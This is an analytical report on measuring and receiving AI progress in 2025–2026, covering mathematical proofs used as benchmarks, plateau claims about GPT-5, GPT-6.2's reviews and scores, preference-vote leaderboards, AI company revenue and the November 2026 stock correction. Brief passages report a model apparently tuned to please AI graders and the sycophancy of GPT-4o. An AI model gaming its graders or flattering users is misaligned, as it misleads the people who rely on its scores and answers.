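Companies turned to open problems partly because ordinary tests now saturate quickly. According to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, a new mathematics benchmark is increasingly unlikely to last more than a year. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to this use of open problems. Tao, one of the signatories, published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett's *25 winners of math’s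 ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* notes that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before.

The medallists argue that solving problems was only a proxy for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they almost always gained new ideas that others could learn and use. A machine can prove a theorem without providing such ideas. Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The proof is strong evidence that AI can prove theorems, but not that it can explain them.

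Proofs and Prompts published two replies to the letter in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered that the standard of understanding has always changed, and that learning which celebrated problems are easy for machines is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed with the medallists about understanding but observed that universities had spent decades rewarding researchers for how many papers they published.

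The medallists' warning that rushed announcements leave no time to cite earlier work also matters for measurement. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026) adds that Lean can confirm a proof but can't show where its ideas came from. A model may have rediscovered a result in an obscure paper, which is much like contamination in an ordinary benchmark. The theorem would still be true, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can invent something.

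If mathematicians share less of their unfinished work, outsiders could find it harder to judge how close people were to a result when an AI reached it. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Three computer scientists had already rushed out a result of their own because of a rumoured AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

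Counting solved problems doesn't give a usable scale either. Aaronson puts the number of results in OpenAI's October release at 372, and Williams puts it at 706. For its collection of open problems, also part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI chooses the problems in advance, so failures count too, and has mathematicians rate each problem's significance. This avoids some of the difficulty. But the collection favours problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and a mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that finding such solutions is only part of research.

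An open problem also works as a test only once, because later models can read the solution. The closest case to a repeated test was on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It states that theircuits needed to compute a certain quantity grow faster than any power of the problem size n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved a minimum growth of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which is a stronger result than OpenAI's exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). But OpenAI released its proof later the same day, and outsiders can't tell whether its system was still working when Anthropic's solution became public.

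## The reception of new models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, three days before Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most reviewers were unhappy with the model. GPT-5 had similarly disappointed people in August 2025, when several publications concluded that AI progress was stalling. More than a year of later results is now available to check that conclusion.

### GPT-5 and the claims of a plateau

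The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) appeared five days after GPT-5's launch. Its subheading described the model as the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models had stalled. Its writer, the computer scientist Cal Newport, said on NPR that people had been promised a transformative technology ever since GPT-4, and that GPT-5 wasn't it (Georgetown University, *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*). Obsolete's rebuttal, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, collects similar reactions from New Scientist, which inferred a slowdown from GPT-5's "modest gains", and the Financial Times, which asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

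In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that larger models will lead to general intelligence, saw good progress in many areas but no giant leap. He pointed out that xAI's Grok 4 did better than GPT-5 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had left that comparison out of its launch presentation, and at least two charts in the presentation had bars that didn't match their numbers.

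Observers who expect rapid progress were lukewarm too. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford gave more weight to people with a good record of judging models in their own fields than to early testers he considered uncritical, and summed up the experts' view as "meh". The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement in mathematical work, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson didn't find the model good at forecasting elections.

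Some of the disappointment came from the launch itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* explains that a new router assigned each GPT-5 prompt to one of four variants, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. Switching between models was broken for much of the first day, and Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Anyone who tried a hard problem that day may have been judging a model meant for easy ones. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, adds that people often judged the fast version when they should have judged the one that reasons at length.

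According to Willison, OpenAI also removed its older models from ChatGPT as soon as a user got GPT-5, with no notice period. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users mourned models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days. Users can reasonably be angry with a company over losing a favourite model, but that loss has no bearing on what the replacement can do.

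### What the measurements showed

New Scientist argued that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, gave Obsolete the examples of MMLU, a knowledge test, and HumanEval, a coding test. The table also includes METR's original estimates of the models' time horizons.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
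| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU, which left only 14, so no later model could gain as much. On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained 26 points, compared with GPT-4's 67, but it cut the failure rate fivefold, from 33% to 6.6%. Both tests had saturated, so they couldn't have shown a larger advance even if there had been one.

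Time horizons have no ceiling. Epoch AI puts the increase at 36 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and finds both consistent with the longer trend. Obsolete, using nearly the same figures, conceded a relative slowdown. But the second increase was smaller because it took less time. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, which works out to one doubling every 6.6 months, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, or one doubling every 6.2 months. On METR's later task set, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5, an increase of about 60 times, or one doubling every five months.

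Epoch AI also compared gains on ordinary benchmarks, using a method it calls naive. For each period, it chose tests that were often cited at the time, especially ones on which the older model had struggled. Both periods show large gains, as expected when the chosen tests leave plenty of room for improvement. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but it can't show that the pace of progress was the same in both periods.

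Better evidence comes from a forecast by Wildeford, whose model extended past trends. It predicted that METR would measure a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, a little below the prediction but well inside the interval. Wildeford did think GPT-5 counted against one hypothesis. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, some people inferred that reinforcement learning might soon make progress extremely fast. If they had been right, GPT-5 should have been far above the trend, and it wasn't. The disappointment was therefore a good reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, but not to expect a plateau.

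Later evidence clearly favoured those who denied that progress had plateaued. In January 2026, Willison called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, an inflection point. The models were only incrementally better, but they could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with a time horizon of about a work week, and OpenAI credited it with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

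The critics were right that GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, which was a few months old, and most of their opponents agreed. But they were wrong to judge the pace of the whole field by the difference between two releases so close together. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who judged that AI advanced more from April 2024 to April 2025 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most of that advance had reached the public before GPT-5, in models with other names.

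The view that AI progress had plateaued was wrong, but it still mattered in Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and the administration soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete attributes such decisions to the belief in a plateau. Mowshowitz is more sceptical, because these officials had favoured the same policies for months and would have found another argument for them.

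### GPT-6.2's reviews and scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Early testers cited in Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too early and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One project reportedly performed worse after days of attempts to improve its code. Testers also praised Astra for finding problems other models had missed, for its unconventional solutions and for its 3D work.

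Individual reviewers were divided as well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, quotes one who "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 Astra and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was delighted by Astra's ability to operate a computer. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 tried the model after the first wave of criticism and, in the title of its article, *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), described the flood of bad reviews right after Astra's release as a little unfair.

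Most of the scores went up. The comparisons below are with GPT-6 Astra unless the table names another model.

| Measure | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | up 5.2 points at under a third of the cost | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | up 9 points at under a third of the cost | OpenAI |
| GDPval v2 (internal version) | up 6.2 points with 22% fewer output tokens | OpenAI |
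| Intelligence Index | up 5 points, second to Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Agent Index | no change | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | level with Claude Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI |

OpenAI also advertised a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) notes that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that the cost comparison is with Fable at maximum effort, a setting few people would have reason to use. One setting lower, Fable and Astra tie at 62 on the Intelligence Index.

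The reviews and scores conflict less than they seem to. Many of the early reviewers were software developers, and outside testers found no gain in coding. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Sol lost three points on the Coding Agent Index, mostly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code. When Astra didn't know a fact, it also guessed wrongly 59% of the time, whereas Artificial Analysis had measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, possibly on an earlier version of the test. A developer who had used the September model for coding would have been right to see little improvement, though that judgment doesn't extend to scientific work.

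Mowshowitz describes Astra as very intelligent but lacking wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems but struggle to work out what the user wants. If that is right, the reviewers noticed a weakness that most benchmarks can't detect. A benchmark task comes with instructions and a scoring rule, so the model rarely has to guess the purpose. In ordinary work, guessing the purpose is often a large part of the job, so a model that is poor at it has a real limitation even if it does well on clearly specified tasks.

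He also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This could inflate its scores on tests that use AI graders, but it can't explain all of its high scores. People grade Artificial Analysis' test of interactive 3D scenes, and Astra leads Fable 5.2 there by 1,318 to 1,271. If those ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons.

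OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had changed the models substantially in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed the changes. That may well explain some of the harshest early reviews, but Mowshowitz still found most feedback negative ten days after the launch. He quotes Altman conceding that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us" on making the models nice to work with.

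### Revenue at OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. The Journal's sources blamed the stall at least partly on GPT-6.2's poor reception.

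That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of the flat period, which lasted about 61 days, from the end of September to the end of November. A bad launch in mid-November can't have stopped growth in October. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime, so customers who wanted a stronger flagship model had to wait or go elsewhere. That may have mattered at least as much as the launch.

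OpenAI's price cuts may also hide growth in usage, since use can grow rapidly while revenue stays flat. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than its predecessor and uses fewer tokens. On the tests where a task costs less than a third as much as before, a customer who pays by the token would have to assign more than three times as much work for OpenAI to earn the same amount. OpenAI hasn't published the usage figures that would show whether use is growing this way, and it declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue. It did say that the annualized revenue of its business for large organisations had doubled in the third quarter.

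Anthropic was growing quickly at the same time. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the figures from the company's stock market filing.

| Company | End of September | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $71 billion | about $81 billion (31 October) |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | about $50 billion (30 November) |

If OpenAI's annualized revenue was also $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined annualized revenue grew about 8% that month, from $121 billion to $131 billion. Customers as a whole were spending more on advanced AI, even though OpenAI's revenue did not grow.

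Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Its accounting revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, or about $68 billion a year. The annualized figure for the end of September was only 5% above that, so October's rise of 14% may have been unusual. Anthropic warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply. But the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, so the growth doesn't depend on a few buyers.

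Forlini reports that Google's Neon model was also well received after its release in late November and was taking market share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Google Cloud grew 103%, according to Ehsan, but that is poor evidence of demand for Google's own models. Google both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so some of the money Google invests comes back as revenue.

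Neon was received more warmly than GPT-6.2, even though it scored much lower on GDPx, which tests work in chip design, biology and other fields. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place by a wide margin, while Neon was behind Fable 5.2 and others.

### What moves reception besides capability

People judge a model against what they expected. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* attributes part of the excitement and dread before GPT-5 to statements by company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Altman had compared AI's abilities to those of a job seeker with a PhD. The name also raised expectations, because GPT-4 had been an enormous improvement on GPT-3. According to Obsolete, OpenAI could have named o3 GPT-5, and Wildeford would have given the name to the earlier o1. Either way, people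 might have seen a large leap in 2024 or early 2025 and a routine update in August 2025.

Frequent releases make each step look small even when progress is steady. Suppose the best possible model improves by 12 points a year on some scale, and three companies each release a model every six months, staggered two months apart. Each new model is six points better than the same company's previous one but only two points better than the latest rival. If a single company released one model every two years, the public would see a jump of 24 points at the same rate of progress.

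GPT-4's launch in March 2023 was close to the second case, since ChatGPT had been running on technology that was about a year old and there were hardly any rivals. *Obsolete* suggests that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" today. By the time GPT-5 launched, at least 136 newer models outperformed GPT-4 on one combined index. GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to the first case. It gained five points on the Intelligence Index, but buyers could already get a similar score from Fable 5.2.

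A model's style affects its reception independently of its ability. Some users wanted GPT-4o back because it was warm and agreeable, and Mowshowitz thinks they missed its sycophancy. A model that flatters users less may be more useful to them and still get worse reviews.

Gains in reliability also matter more on longer tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will complete a 50-step task 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Halving the error rate raises this to 61%. Someone who asks one-step questions would get good answers 99% of the time instead of 98% and might never notice, while someone who delegates long tasks would find that the model now usually succeeds where it used to fail. This may be what Willison noticed in late 2025, when small improvements suddenly made harder problems feasible.

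Many people never ask questions that would show the difference between two good models. Wildeford estimates that 98% of ChatGPT's users in August 2025 paid nothing for it, and argues that speed, cost and reliability limited many business uses more than a lack of intelligence did. For those users GPT-5 was a considerable improvement, because it was fast, made fewer factual errors and spared them a confusing menu of models. Mowshowitz says that use of OpenAI's models rose after the launch, and Altman told journalists that business demand had doubled. The professional testers who wrote the early reviews had mostly been using o3 already, so they had the least to gain from GPT-5.

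### How preference votes work

Preference votes seem to avoid the quirks of individual reviewers, because thousands of people take part without knowing which model they are judging. On Arena, the best-known site, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes. In the usual formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

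P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A model doesn't have to meet every rival, since beating a model that has beaten others also counts in its favour.

The ratings depend on what people ask. Suppose the better of two models wins 90% of votes on prompts hard enough to show a difference, and 50% on all others, where both answers are fine. The better model's rating lead shrinks as the share of hard prompts falls.

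| Share of prompts that show a difference | Better model's share of votes | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 20% | 58% | 56 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 |
| 5% | 52% | 14 |

The difference in ability on hard prompts is the same in every row. As models improve, they answer more of the everyday prompts well enough, so votes split more evenly even if the models' abilities remain as far apart. This could account for the narrow 25-point gap that Stanford HAI found among the top four companies. Collecting more votes would measure the small lead more precisely but wouldn't make it larger.

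Voters may also miss differences that exist. Wildeford compares them to drinkers who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. As answers to hard questions get better, it takes more expertise to see which one is right, and voters who lack that expertise will probably judge by tone, length or layout. Arena has tried to correct for some of this by estimating how much length and formatting affect votes and subtracting that effect. This works for features a program can count, but flattery and false confidence are harder to remove.

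Companies can also raise their scores by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies do this. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors above their true rating. With a standard error of 10 points, that is 20 points, nearly as large as the gap among the top four companies. New votes after release would gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version whose style voters like best.

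The same paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on Arena data poses the same problem as tuning to a benchmark, except that the target is what Arena's voters prefer. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

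Votes can also conflict with press coverage. GPT-5 narrowly took first place on Arena in the same weeks that the articles about a plateau appeared. Neither the votes nor the articles were a good measure of how much the model had improved, because voters barely preferred GPT-5 to Google's Gemini and journalists were comparing it with what they had hoped for.

### Cheaper models and usage shares

The Information has reported that developers are losing interest in the most advanced models, and prices help explain why. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol as their default model.

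Whether the better model is worth its price depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose a task costs $3.00 with the expensive model and $0.45 with the cheap one, and the expensive model succeeds three percentage points more often. Over a hundred tasks, it prevents three failures for an extra $255, so it is worth using only if a failure costs more than $85. A mistake in a legal contract or a change to a bank's software might cost that much, but a mistake in a draft email probably would not. When both models nearly always succeed, the expensive one usually prevents too few failures to justify its price.

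A developer who switches to a cheaper model has found that it is good enough for the work at hand. The switch doesn't show that progress at the top has stopped, and such a good cheap model is itself a sign of progress. OpenAI, for example, took about 11 weeks to match GPT-6 Astra's index score at 15% of the cost. However, the most capable models may bring in less money than one would expect from their scores, because fewer customers have tasks that need them.

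Usage shares are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Services such as OpenRouter usually report them in tokens, so a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work loses share. If a model accounts for 20% of all tokens and its successor does the same tasks with 22% fewer, its share falls to about 16%, although nobody has stopped using it. Cheap models also gain share in tokens much faster than in revenue. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, so they will probably try a new release sooner than a large company with a yearly contract. Neon's gains on OpenRouter show that developers were curious and perhaps impressed, but it will take longer to see whether they stay.

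### What people expect next

Expectations, which appear to influence reception, can differ widely between groups. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

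The agreement about the present is a little surprising, because Anthropic's employees work with the technology every day and can use models that the public can't. It suggests that most of the disagreement about the future doesn't come from ignorance of current models. People may instead differ about whether recent progress will continue, or about how far today's models are from making a major discovery. Both groups could still be wrong about the present, and Anthropic's employees have a financial stake in rapid progress as well as better information about it.

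The gap also means that the same launch can produce opposite reactions. Someone who expects Nobel-level discoveries within four years needs to see large improvements several times a year and will find a model that is on trend merely adequate, while someone who expects little may find it startling. Both groups answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs, so their expectations may have changed since.

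## Share prices and the correction of November 2026

US share prices peaked on 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. By 20 November, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had fallen 11.6%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the chip maker Nvidia 47.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

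### The fall and the partial recovery

The Nasdaq entered a correction in the first week of November, just after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on new data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an index of chip makers was down as much as 11.2% during trading on 5 November. By then, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, had lost at least half their value since 6 October.

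The S&P 500 entered a correction on 20 November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, gives its close that day as 6,918, after seven straight days of losses. AI shares rallied the following Monday, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on 12 November. By 3 December the S&P 500 had regained just over half of its loss.

It fell again on 4 December, by 1.5% to 7,297, about 7% below its record. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also reports that the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187 and Nvidia 7.8%.

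Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion in the largest public offering ever (Anthropic, 2026). *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day up 17%. They fell 8.5% the next day. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) describes their first close below the offer price, and *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) covers the rebound.

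| Anthropic's shares | Price | Compared with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, highest | $115.10 | +39% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| Lowest that week | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 1 December, early afternoon | about $112 | +35% |

The close on 30 November was 44% above the previous week's low. Claude's capability is very unlikely to have changed that much in a few days.

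### Causes that concern demand

Most reports blamed the fall on doubts about whether AI will earn enough to justify the money going into it. Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) calls this the main worry behind the two-month fall. The worry returned on 4 December with news that OpenAI's revenue was behind target. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that shares of SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day.

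Anthropic faced similar doubts. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, about half of it in the next five years. Spending over those five years would average roughly $90 billion a year, more than the company's annualized revenue at the end of October. Apple was also reportedly developing an AI agent that could compete with Anthropic's products.

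Professional investors shared the concern about overspending. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites Bank of America's November survey, in which a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were investing too much in AI. ("Net" means the share who said too much minus the share who said too little.)

These worries were mostly about future demand for chips, because current demand was still growing fast. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. Nvidia raised its revenue outlook, yet its shares fell 23% that week. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Dow Jones that investors feared the spending boom had peaked, although he saw no compelling evidence yet that it had.

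### Causes that concern neither demand nor capability

Companies increasingly build data centres with borrowed money, and borrowing became more expensive. Croucher cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the largest US cloud companies now spend more cash than their operations bring in. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. SpaceX, which also invests heavily in AI, had to offer 8.3% interest on a $32 billion debt sale.

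General interest rates explain the daily price changes less well. On 1 December the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.93% to 5.05%, which should hurt shares, but AI shares rose. On 4 December the yield fell, and so did AI shares. Rates may still have mattered over the whole period, since Reuters traces the financing worries about companies like CoreWeave to rate rises in late summer.

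The data-centre limits could restrict how much computing power companies can install, though they have little to do with whether models are improving. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028. Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026) also lists the election results among the causes of the fall on 20 November.

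Nvidia also had problems of its own. Huang resigned after a personal scandal, and members of Congress were investigating how some of the company's advanced chips had reached China. Reuters reported on 20 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% on 2 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) attributes this to lawmakers' dissatisfaction with Huang's explanations. The fall on 4 December came after a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) lists that report first among the day's causes.

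The scandal probably made the correction worse, but it can't explain how the correction started, because the Nasdaq was already in one a week before Huang resigned.

### How often the coverage mentions stalled capability

Ten market reports published between 5 November and 4 December give causes for the falls. Three are from the Associated Press, two each from Reuters and Fortune, and one each from Axios, Dow Jones and Xinhua. None says that AI models have stopped improving. The word "slowdown" in the Dow Jones headline refers to spending.

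Xinhua comes closest by linking OpenAI's flat revenue to the muted response to GPT-6.2. That link concerns reception, and it can explain only the later part of the correction, because OpenAI released the model 12 days after the rout of 5 November.

Critics of AI do mention limits on capability. A week before the low, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models lack reliability. But he put as much weight on price wars and missing profits, and allowed that models may be improving, but not fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. According to a study published on 10 November, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Stanford AI100 report*, scaling (building ever larger models) is hitting limits. None of the ten reports mentions the study.

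This is a small sample, and journalists usually look for causes after prices have moved and can't test them. Doubts about profits can also stem from doubts about capability. An investor who expects AI to replace many office workers soon will expect much more revenue than one who doesn't, but either could tell a reporter that they are worried about "return on investment". The coverage therefore can't rule out that some investors sold because they thought capability had stalled, but it gives little support to the idea that this was a major cause.

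### Prices beside the technical events

If share prices followed capability, some of autumn's technical results should show up in them.

| Date | Technical event | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI releases its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | S&P 500, Nasdaq and Nvidia at records |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 | S&P 500 falls for the fourth day in a row |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | S&P 500 −3.6%, Anthropic −8.5% |
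| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | AI shares rally, but Anthropic falls about 1.5% |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication (OpenAI) | Anthropic −6.5% |
| 1 December | New models from Amazon and Nvidia, encryption result from Anthropic | Amazon +1.5%, Nvidia +2.7%, Anthropic first down, then up |

Anthropic's shares did badly just after its most famous result. The proof may have come out too late to affect trading on Friday, 20 November, but the shares also missed Monday's rally. They then rose more than 10% on each of two consecutive trading days, the second being 30 November. The whole sector was recovering at the time, and nothing in the coverage links the gains to mathematics, though investors may have taken a week to appreciate the proofs.

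A famous theorem may also be worth little to shareholders. It has no obvious buyers, and OpenAI had already shown in September that AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem.

The encryption result is the clearest case of technical news affecting a share price. Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems that encryption relies on, though nobody can yet use it for practical attacks. The Associated Press reports that the shares fell more than 4% and then rose 5.2%. The finding could attract customers or bring tighter regulation, so it isn't obvious which way the price should have moved.

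Business deals had larger effects that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that the chip maker Cerebras rose 17.3% after announcing a partnership with Nvidia, and AMD rose 8.4% after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors. Amazon gained 1.5% after releasing its Ergo model. The comparison is rough because one model is a small part of Amazon's business, but investors can judge future revenue more directly from a signed deal than from a new model.

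### When better models lowered share prices

DeepSeek released R1 shortly before the sell-off of January 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and its price per token was about one twenty-seventh that of o1-preview. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares that episode with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best US models in July 2026.

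| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |

The overall falls were almost the same size, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Investors inferred that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected, which was bad for Nvidia. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap, so it gave investors less reason to expect lower chip sales. It mainly threatened other Chinese developers, especially Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best model with downloadable weights.

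Demand for AI chips didn't decline in the 18 months after R1, because cheaper models led people to use AI more. Nvidia's 17% fall in share price was therefore a poor guide to its future sales and to AI progress, which had just taken a step forward.

Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused all of these price changes. Both periods fell within an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the US and Iran. But a general market fall can't easily explain why Zhipu AI lost a third of its value while Alibaba lost 0.7%.

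### Event studies of model releases

Single episodes are hard to interpret because other news arrives at the same time. Event studies average price changes around many similar events, so that the effects of unrelated news should partly cancel out.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 from other developers. They measured growth in AI use with OpenRouter data from January 2024 to April 2026. They then estimated how closely each US company's share price had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the fifth of companies with the strongest link against the fifth with the weakest.

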